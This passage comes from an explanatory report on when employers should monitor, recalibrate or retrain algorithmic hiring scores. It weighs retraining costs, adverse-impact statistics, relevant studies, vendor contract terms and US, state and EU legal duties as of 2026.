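| 8 | 8 | 1 | $40,000 |

Each retraining costs $200,000, and the best single retraining saves $100,000. Retraining in quarters 3 and 6 would save at most $135,000 and cost $400,000. Even retraining every quarter would save only $180,000, less than the cost of retraining once.

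The formula allows too many retrainings here because its proof assumes both the most recent possible data and the longest possible use of the new model. In practice, retraining later provides more recent data but leaves less time to use the model. In an example by Regol and colleagues, the formula ruled out retraining only when $\alpha$ was above 0.96, while the best schedule in hindsight had already stopped retraining at about 0.5. The formula can also allow too few retrainings when retraining is nearly free, because it always gives a number below eight even though the best policy may be to retrain in all eight quarters. A direct count is safer because the formula can err in either direction.

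Any one of these changes would bring the best saving up to the cost of retraining, or the cost down to the saving:

- Retraining costs $100,000 instead of $200,000.
- A wrong decision costs $1,000 instead of $500.
- The employer makes 2,000 decisions a quarter.
- Each newer quarter of data is worth two points of accuracy.

The best saving rises to $210,000 if the horizon is 12 quarters, or if it is eight quarters and the model is already a year out of date at the start. If the employer has to revalidate the score this year anyway, that expense doesn't belong in the comparison. If revalidation accounts for $120,000 of the $200,000, retraining adds only $80,000 and could pay for itself.

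A sudden change can justify retraining sooner than a gradual decline does. If chatbots make an important input useless and the error rate jumps by eight points, the employer makes 80 more wrong decisions a quarter. A new model that recovered the whole loss would save $40,000 a quarter and repay its cost in five quarters. Delay reduces the saving, however. In the original case, the most the employer can save falls from $100,000 to $60,000 if checking the new model takes two quarters before it can go live.

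The least reliable number in this calculation is $L$. The employer could estimate it by training models on data from successive quarters and testing them on the same later hires, but a sample of 100 hires would be too small to detect a gain of one point. If two models disagree about 10% of people, chance alone moves the difference in their error rates by about three points in a sample that size. A difference between models trained two years apart is easier to detect, and the employer can divide it by eight to get the average quarterly gain, although the gain from retraining after a sudden change might be larger than that average.

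### Mistakes that cost the employer nothing

The best single retraining in the worked case prevents at most 200 wrong decisions. Suppose half of them are rejections of people who would have done well. These rejections may cost the employer almost nothing if it can hire other good applicants instead. Preventing the other 100 mistakes saves it at most $50,000, so retraining looks even less worthwhile.

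If each of the 100 rejected applicants loses $2,000 in pay while looking for another job, they lose $200,000 altogether, which brings the total benefit of retraining to $250,000. That total is too high if the same number of people get jobs either way, because whoever was hired in each rejected applicant's place avoided a longer search. Even so, the employer's calculation gives the same result whether the model spreads its wrong rejections evenly or concentrates them on Group B.

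An employer can correct for this by assigning a monetary cost to wrong rejections, or by setting a limit on them regardless of cost. Both require estimating how rejected applicants would have performed, for example through the random hiring described earlier.

### What retraining involves in hiring

Training a model on a thousand personnel records takes little computing. Most of the expense is in getting the records and showing that the new score is fit to use. The support employer gets 100 new outcomes a quarter, so it would have to wait ten quarters for 1,000. If it trains on only the latest quarter, its data will be current, but a model trained on 100 people may well be worse than the old one.

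When the job has changed, the employer needs a new job analysis before it collects new data, because a model trained on ratings from the old job would select people for that job. After retraining, the employer has to validate the new score, because the original study tested different weights. It also needs a new bias audit, because the gaps between groups did not stay steady when models were refitted in John's credit simulation.

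A new model also makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. If the model changed between March and April, a score of 62 may mean different things in each month, and an applicant on file from March could lose a place only because of when they applied. The employer can avoid this by changing models between hiring rounds or by rescoring every open application with the new model. Scores stored for monitoring are also hard to compare across models, so the employer should run both models on the same applicants for at least a quarter before retiring the old one.

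### Cheaper remedies

The quickest change is to move the pass mark. The support employer's model passes 40% of beginners and 70% of experienced applicants. If a lower mark passed 60% and 80%, Group A's pass rate would rise from 55% to 70% and Group B's from 43% to 62%, lifting the impact ratio from 0.78 to 0.89. The shortlist would grow from 478 people to 652, giving recruiters 174 more people to interview each quarter. There would still be only 100 jobs, and the gap may reappear at the interview stage.

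Recalibration needs far fewer outcomes than retraining. If about 60% of recent hires succeed, a sample of 92 is enough to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. Recalibration is useful when the employer passes everyone above a set predicted chance of success, for example 50%. If the employer instead takes a fixed number from the top, applying the same correction to everyone doesn't change who is selected, because the order of applicants stays the same.

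An employer can also stop using the score in the jobs where it has failed. This option is attractive when the problems are concentrated in a few jobs, as they were in the pymetrics records. The employer should confirm the result with later data if it can.

Withdrawing the score removes its errors, but the employer still has to choose among the same 1,000 applicants. Whatever replaces the score, whether a structured interview, a different test or recruiters reading CVs, needs the same scrutiny, because it may have problems the employer hasn't measured.

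### Legal limits on changing scores

In the United States, an employer cannot close a gap by giving each group its own pass mark. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 amended Title VII to forbid employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to public employment offices' practice of converting GATB scores to percentiles within racial groups, so a Black applicant and a White applicant could receive the same reported score for different numbers of correct answers.

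The separate thresholds that John tested in lending, and that Asiaee and Aryan tested in simulations, would violate this ban if a US employer applied them to a hiring test by race or sex. Recalibrating scores separately by race or sex would violate it too. Lowering the pass mark for everyone does not adjust scores by group, but the employer's reason for doing it can still matter.

The leading case on that point is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave promotion exams to firefighters, and no Black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion. The city threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit over adverse impact. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. The Court held that before an employer takes such a race-based step to avoid liability for adverse impact, it needs a "strong basis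 in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable.

A gap in pass rates is not enough to justify abandoning a score. The employer would need strong evidence that the test was not job-related, or that the employer had refused an equally valid alternative with less adverse impact. Validity evidence therefore matters whether the employer is deciding to abandon a score or to keep it.

In *Ricci*, the Court did not stop employers from considering, before a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. This suggests that the support employer takes less legal risk if it changes its model between hiring rounds, for reasons of validity, and applies the new version to all applicants. Rescoring shortlisted applicants because of the shortlist's racial make-up is much closer to what New Haven did. Many cases in between are uncertain, such as when a developer uses group data during training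 to reduce a gap and then scores every applicant with the same formula. *Ricci* concerned an exam that people had already taken, and the Court did not say how to treat that kind of redesign.

### Learning only from past hires

Retraining can also preserve the mistake it was supposed to correct. Suppose the support employer has hired five former waiters and five former warehouse workers, and that 60% of hires from each group would succeed in the long run. By chance, four of the waiters succeed but only two of the warehouse workers do. Two or fewer successes out of five would happen about one time in three.

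The retrained model now predicts success rates of 80% for waiters and 40% for warehouse workers. The employer hires many more waiters, about 60% of them succeed, and the next retraining corrects the estimate. But the employer hires no more warehouse workers, because all the other applicants score higher, so the estimate for warehouse workers stays at 40% through every later retraining. The employer finds out that it has overestimated people by hiring them, but it can keep underestimating people it never hires.

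Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested a way to avoid this problem. Their data covered 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company from January 2016 to April 2019. The company rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only 10% of its interviews led to a hire. The models predicted whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer if interviewed, so the study measured success by the company's own hiring decisions.

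Li and colleagues fitted their first model to applicants from 2016 and 2017, then simulated its choices among the 39,947 who applied later. An updated version retrained after every 100 applicants, adding the outcomes of people it had selected. An exploring version did the same but also gave a bonus to unusual applicants, from whom it had more to learn:

$$\text{score}(x)=\hat p(x)+1.96\,B(x)$$

Here $\hat p(x)$ is the predicted chance of being hired, and $B(x)$ is larger for applicants whose characteristics are rare in the training data. In a simplified case where applicants fall into separate categories, $B$ is $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a category with $n$ outcomes. Warehouse workers, with five outcomes and a 40% success rate, would score 0.40 + 0.88, or 1.28. Waiters, with 100 outcomes and a 60% success rate, would score 0.60 + 0.20, or 0.80, so the employer would try more warehouse workers. If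 the warehouse workers' true rate was 40%, their score would drop below the waiters' after about 25 outcomes.

In an earlier draft of the study, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2021) also reported results for a static model that never retrained:

| How the company chooses whom to interview | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Estimated share who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 10% |
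| Static model | 2% | 24% |
| Updated model | 5% | 35% |
| Exploring model | 24% | 33% |

Retraining improved the model's choices considerably, but the model still selected Black and Hispanic applicants only half as often as the recruiters did. The final version of the study reports much the same shares, with hiring rates of 32% for the updated model and 27% for the exploring one. If that five-point difference is real, exploration lowers the hiring rate. However, the exploring model did at least as well as the updated one among people the company had interviewed.

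No company used these models to make decisions, and Li and colleagues had outcomes only for people whom recruiters had interviewed. They estimated outcomes for everyone else from interviewed applicants with similar records. This would overstate the models' success if recruiters had used information missing from the data to reject weak applicants. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which is some evidence that this did not happen. The evidence on job performance is much thinner because the training data included ratings for only 296 people.

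The study also found that, among the people interviewed, those whose records most resembled the recruiters' usual choices were no more likely to be hired than the others. Withdrawing a model and relying on recruiters' judgement of résumés instead would probably have made selection at this company worse.

Neither the updated nor the exploring model showed clear learning during the 16 months of real data, so Li and colleagues simulated a larger change. They steadily raised Black applicants' chance of being hired during 2018 until all of them would have been hired if interviewed, and kept everyone else's chances the same. To separate learning from changes in the applicant pool, they scored one fixed set of applicants from early 2019 with each model as it stood at different dates in 2018.

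The exploring model first picked more Black applicants because its predictions for them were uncertain, then raised those predictions as results came in. By the end it selected Black applicants almost exclusively. The updated model was much slower to learn that their chances had improved because it had selected so few of them to begin with. Exploring helped most when the improving group was one the updated model rarely chose. When Li and colleagues made a group's chances fall instead, the exploring model selected far fewer of its members. The simulated changes were far bigger than an employer is likely to see, so the results show which model learns faster but not how quickly either would learn in practice.

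The exploring model used race and sex as inputs, so a US employer that adopted it would risk breaking the ban on adjusting scores. When race, ethnicity and sex were removed, 14% of the applicants it chose were still Black or Hispanic, a larger share than among the recruiters' choices, and the estimated hiring rate fell slightly. The support employer could explore by work history instead. A mistake at the interview stage wastes only about an hour, but interviews show only who interviews well. To learn who performs well in the job, the employer also has to hire some of these applicants.

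### What prompts vendors to update

Employers that license a score from a vendor may not control when it changes. HireVue, which sells recorded video interviews and assessments, gives several reasons for updating a live model: score gaps between demographic groups, changes in the job or candidate pool, new laws and improvements to its own products. HireVue's *What can be reviewed during a Model Maintenance and Update* lists the assessment's content, its technology, applicants' performance and adverse impact as possible subjects of review.

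According to HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide*, monitoring can include adverse-impact analysis if the employer provides demographic data, and HireVue may adjust, update or redeploy a model if it finds a meaningful problem with fairness, validity or performance. *Train, Validate, Re-train* adds that HireVue removes any factor it finds contributes to bias. HireVue argues that removing factors need not reduce accuracy much because an interview supplies so many other data points. The customer should still ask for validity evidence after each removal, since a factor can widen a gap between groups and also predict performance.

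When HireVue updates an assessment, it also moves the customer to the latest version if there is a newer one. An employer that asked for help with a gap in one job may get both a correction and a product upgrade. If pass rates then change, the employer won't know which was responsible unless the vendor scores the same stored applicants at each step. Employers should ask for this in the contract, along with the numerical results that would trigger an update and advance notice of it.

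### Matching the remedy to the cause

An employer should check the rows of the table below in order, because a fault in an earlier row can look like a fault in any later row. More than one row may apply.

| What the employer finds | What to do first | When to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Stored applicants now get different scores, or the form or CV software records their data differently | Correct the fault or restore the old version, then rescore the people affected | Only after the data are reliable again |
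| The job has changed | Carry out a new job analysis and revalidate the score, suspending it if it measures skills the job no longer needs | When enough people have ratings in the new job |
| The mix of applicants has changed, but people with the same data succeed as often as before | Keep the model, and check that any input behind a group gap matters for the job | If an equally valid model could have a smaller gap |
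| Success rates have changed, but the ranking still holds | Recalibrate, using the same correction for every group | If the ranking later weakens |
| An input no longer predicts success | Stop relying on it and check how well the remaining inputs work together | If the expected saving, including any price put on wrong rejections, exceeds the full cost |
| The score fails in only a few jobs | Stop using it in those jobs | If those jobs can supply enough outcomes |
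| There are too few outcomes for a new kind of applicant | Interview and hire some of them at random from below the pass mark | When their results are in |
| No remedy produces evidence that the score is valid | Withdraw it and validate a replacement | Only as part of developing a new score |

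## Who must monitor, and how often

Before an employer can choose among these remedies, someone has to notice a problem and find its cause. If the employer licenses its score from a vendor, each company holds part of the evidence. The vendor controls the model and knows when it changed. The employer knows whom it hired and how they performed, and it often has the only record of applicants' race and sex.

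### What the vendor and the employer each know

In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) reviewed research and regulation on hiring tools built from several companies' components. One firm may supply the software that reads CVs and another the model that ranks applicants, while the employer sets the pass mark. Each component can look unbiased when tested separately but still contribute to biased results when combined with the others. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that an employer whose results become less fair can't tell whether its applicants changed or the vendor updated the algorithm. Vendors may not keep old versions of a model, and employers may not log their own settings.

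They illustrate this with a fictional vendor that, eighteen months into a contract, buys the company that makes its matching model. The fairness documents describe a different version of the model from the one in use. When a recruiter notices that the system filters out some groups more than others, the vendor blames the employer's pass marks and the employer blames the model. Nobody can establish whether the gap existed before the takeover.

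Sharma and Molamohammadi go further, arguing that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system even if everyone cooperated. That seems too strong. If the vendor has kept the old model and the employer has kept the original applications, they can carry out the full replay described earlier. The difficulty is that neither company may have kept what the other needs, which a contract can fix:

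| Evidence | Who usually has it | Useful contract term |
|---|---|---|
| Which version of the model produced each score | Vendor | Record the version with every score and give notice before an update |
| Old versions of the model | Vendor | Keep them for an agreed period and rescore stored applicants on request |
| Original applications | Employer, or the job platform that collected them | Let the employer export them in their original form |
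| Applicants' race and sex | Employer, if it asks | Share them for testing only |
| Performance ratings and retention | Employer | Send them to the vendor regularly if the vendor does the revalidation |
| Results at other employers | Vendor | Tell the employer if other clients' pass rates moved at the same time |

The last row covers a comparison across clients, which an employer can't make alone. If pass rates fall at 20 unrelated clients in the week of an update, the update is the likely cause. If they fall at only one client, the vendor should look first at that client's applicants and settings.

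Sharma and Molamohammadi also want contracts to specify who corrects a problem, by when and at whose expense, and to bind any company that later buys the vendor. They offer their proposals as starting points and collected no new data, so the paper doesn't show how often employers face this problem or how well such terms work.

### When a validity study is out of date

Under section 5K of the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), an employer that has shown validity needs no further study until the old one is due for review. There are "no absolutes" in deciding when a review is due. The employer should consider all the circumstances, including how it validated the score and any changes in the job and "the relevant labor market". Section 5K refers to section 3B, which, in the version the EEOC applies, adds only that an employer may keep using a test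 until it should "reasonably be reviewed for currency".

The Guidelines therefore set no interval or threshold. But they go beyond the advice to monitor only the job, because they also cover the labour market, where applicants come from. The support employer should consider the growth in beginners from Group B, although this growth doesn't prove that the employer's old study is out of date.

Many employers rely on someone else's validity study. Under section 7, reprinted by FindLaw, the borrowed study should examine fairness for each race, sex and ethnic group that is a significant factor in the employer's labour market. A group can become significant after the employer adopts the score. If the employer can't feasibly run its own fairness study, it may keep using the borrowed one until it can, or until research elsewhere shows the test to be unfair. Section 8, in FindLaw's *Cooperative studies*,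 lets employers share a validity study unless something about one employer's situation is likely to affect validity significantly.

Adverse impact has a firmer timetable, since the Guidelines call for employers to check for it at least once a year. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) says they should keep records on each racial or national-origin group that makes up more than 2% of the local labour force.

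### The challenge to the Guidelines

*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, the June 9, 2026 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, rejects the Guidelines for two main reasons. One is that they push employers towards race-based decisions. Nearly every hiring procedure affects some group more than another, so an employer that fears a lawsuit may adjust its choices to even out the numbers. The opinion uses New Haven's cancelled firefighter promotions as its example.

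The other reason is the burden of proving validity. The opinion counts 34 "essential" requirements for documenting a study that correlates scores with performance. It argues that an employer should have to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. It also argues that aptitude tests are presumptively job-related. Under this approach, a challenger would have to prove that the practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one.

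Under the Guidelines, the support employer, with its impact ratio of 0.78, would need evidence that its score predicts performance, whereas under the opinion it would need only a plausible reason to prefer experienced people, even though years of experience generally predict performance poorly. It could also argue that the change in who applied caused the gap. The other side could reply that the change would have had no effect if the model hadn't favoured experience.

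National Law Review defends the Guidelines as a safe harbour and a roadmap for employers, because they set out an accepted way to prove that a test is justified. Title VII itself provides for both adverse impact claims and the employer's defence, so withdrawing the Guidelines would leave employers with the same liability and less guidance on how to defend themselves. Courts might also keep using the Guidelines' validation principles after a withdrawal.

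The opinion doesn't have the force of law, and employers can still be liable for adverse impact, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out. But federal agencies are acting on it or moving in the same direction:

- OPM, which has dropped the Guidelines from its federal hiring rules, still requires selection practices to be job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis.
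- The Labor Department's office for federal contractors withdrew a set of rules from October 26, 2026, in OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*. HR Daily Advisor reports that these included its version of the Guidelines. The stated reason was President Trump's 2025 order revoking the executive order behind the rules.
- The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines in two parts. Its agenda projected a final rule on the interpretive part in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027. The recordkeeping part has to go through public comment first.

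A proposal to rescind the EEOC's version of the Guidelines went to the White House for review in October 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. That version stays in the federal code until a final rule removing it takes effect.

### The vote on workforce reports

On July 21, 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending its mandatory demographic reports. The best known is the EEO-1, in which companies with at least 100 employees report each year how many staff they have by sex, race and job category. The EEOC (2026) argues that collecting this information without an allegation of discrimination may be unconstitutional, and that doing so may encourage employers to discriminate to correct statistical imbalances. It says it can request data from an employer when it investigates a charge. The agency has estimated that the reports take employers 5.2 million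 hours a year and cost them about $273 million.

Kalpana Kotagal, who cast the dissenting vote, said the agency was "kneecapping its ability to protect workers" (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The law firm Seyfarth reports that Kotagal also listed ways employers could still use demographic data, including in validation studies and self-assessments. Andrea Lucas, the EEOC chair, replied by citing the Justice Department opinion.

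Losing the EEO-1 would have little direct effect on monitoring a hiring score, because the report counts employees and doesn't cover applicants. The Guidelines' requirement to keep demographic records is separate, as DirectEmployers (2026) notes, and the July proposal would not change it. The EEOC's plan to rescind that requirement matters more for monitoring, because an employer can't calculate selection rates without applicant records.

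### Duties in New York, California, Colorado and the European Union

States, cities and the European Union have rules of their own, and several start dates have moved.

Under Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The law doesn't set a failing result or require the auditor to examine validity. For tools that produce a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss a gap at a higher pass mark. In the earlier example of two equally large groups whose averages differ by 0.15 standard deviations, the impact ratio is 0.89 at the median but 0.76 when the employer selects the top tenth of Group A.

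California's civil rights rules on automated hiring took effect in October 2025. They don't require a bias test, but a court can consider whether an employer tested its system, how recently, and what it did about the results. A test done before a large change in applicants would presumably carry less weight. The state's separate privacy rules require larger businesses to assess the risks of software that fully or substantially replaces human judgement in hiring. The first assessments of existing systems are due by the end of 2027.

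Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required annual impact assessments. Sharma and Molamohammadi list it as taking effect in June 2026, but in May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law due to start on January 1, 2027. The new law focuses on telling applicants about automated decisions, explaining rejections and offering human review.

The European Union's AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk. Its rules for such systems were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but in May EU legislators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027. Vendors will have to monitor their systems for as long as customers use them. Employers will have to follow the vendor's instructions for monitoring and report risks. Employers who control the data going into the system will also have to make sure it is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose.

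| Rules | What to measure | How often | Whose data | If applicants change | If the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both together | Every year | The employer's past applicants, with pooled or test data allowed in some cases | No early audit | No early audit |
| California civil rights rules | Nothing specific | No set interval | The employer's, with records kept for four years | No automatic review | No automatic review |
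| California privacy rules | Risks to applicants and the safeguards against them | At least every three years | The employer's | Update within 45 days if the change materially raises the risks | The same |
| Colorado, from 2027 | No periodic bias test | No set interval | Not specified | No automatic review | No automatic review |
| European Union, from December 2027 | Performance, risks and continued compliance | Throughout the system's use | The vendor's, including data from employers | No automatic reassessment, but the vendor's monitoring should cover it | New conformity assessment after a substantial modification |

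None of these rules requires a new bias test solely because the applicant pool has changed. The EU rules come closest to requiring continuous monitoring, but they let the vendor decide what to measure. Sharma and Molamohammadi criticise them for being unclear about how much a system must change before the vendor has to reassess it.

### New York's pooled audits

New York lets several employers rely on one audit that combines their applicants' data. An employer that has already used the tool must contribute its own data, but the rule sets no minimum amount. The case for pooling is that many employers have too few applicants for a meaningful test, and a new customer has no data from the tool yet. Pooling also spares a vendor's clients from each paying for a separate audit.

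Pooling can also hide the employer that most needs attention. Suppose nine employers each have 500 applicants from Group A and 500 from Group B, and each passes 55% of Group A and 54% of Group B. The support employer joins the audit with 400 applicants from Group A and 600 from Group B. It passes 55% of Group A and 43% of Group B. The pooled impact ratio is 0.96, and all ten employers can publish that figure, although the support employer's own ratio is 0.78.

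Bommasani and colleagues recommend separate figures for each position, but many small positions would then have results too uncertain to use. An audit could publish both the pooled figure and the figure for each employer or position, along with the smallest gap it could reliably detect from the data.

Better calculations won't help much if employers don't publish them. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite a study that found audit reports from only about 5% of the employers it checked. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, because some may have decided that their software falls outside the law's definition. Sharma and Molamohammadi also cite an analysis of 116 audits, which found that demographic data was widely missing.

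### Whether vendors are responsible too

New York places its audit duty on employers, but a vendor may be liable under federal discrimination law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday after he applied unsuccessfully more than 100 times to employers that used its platform. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated screening to its software. In May 2025 the court let the age-discrimination claims go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

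Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software discriminates. But if the agency theory holds, a vendor can't leave all responsibility for screening results to its customers and has more reason to monitor those results. The Justice Department opinion expressly leaves age-discrimination law aside, so it doesn't remove this risk.

### Annual audits or continuous monitoring

An annual audit is slow to detect new bias partly because it averages results over the year. Suppose 55% of Group A pass throughout, while Group B's pass rate is 55% for the first two quarters and then drops to 43%. If applicant numbers stay at today's level, Group B's rate for the year is 49% and its impact ratio is 0.89. The gap is statistically significant, but an employer that looks only at the four-fifths line will miss it. In the next annual audit, the ratio will be 0.78, which is below the line. By then the lower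 pass rate will have lasted six quarters, and 432 more people from Group B will have failed than if the group had passed at Group A's rate. A quarterly check would have detected the gap after the first 72 of these additional failures.

Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend audits at least every quarter, and also after a vendor update or a substantial change in applicants, job requirements or pass marks. Hiring an outside auditor each time would quadruple the fee, but an employer can count its own applicants for much less. The EEOC's estimates for its workforce reports work out to about $52 an hour. At that rate, ten hours of counting a quarter would cost around $2,100 a year. Revalidation costs far more, and the support employer gets too few ratings to repeat it every quarter.

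A small employer gains little from testing its pass rates every quarter, but it should still record them and pool them over a longer period. It can also ask its vendor to rescore a stored batch of applications after every update.

The strongest argument against frequent monitoring is legal. Each check creates a record that a rejected applicant's lawyer could use to show that the employer knew about a gap and did nothing. An employer that reacts by changing results for racial reasons risks being sued by the people the change disadvantages, as New Haven was. National Law Review advises having lawyers direct the analysis so that it is privileged, which means the employer may not have to disclose it. But privilege generally doesn't cover the underlying applicant data, and New York requires employers to publish their audit summaries.

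Having no records is risky too. Under the Guidelines, agencies may infer adverse impact when an employer has not kept the required data and has too few members of a group in the job. The employer would also lack evidence to defend its score. National Law Review warns that the duty to preserve evidence for litigation would continue even if the EEOC dropped its recordkeeping rules, so destroying old records could itself be a violation.

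An employer can reduce the legal risk by deciding in advance how it will respond when a check finds a gap. For example, if a ratio falls below 0.8 and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, the employer could replay stored applicants within 30 days, then review whether the inputs behind the gap matter for the job. Its records would then show that it investigated the gap without committing to change anyone's result because of race or sex.
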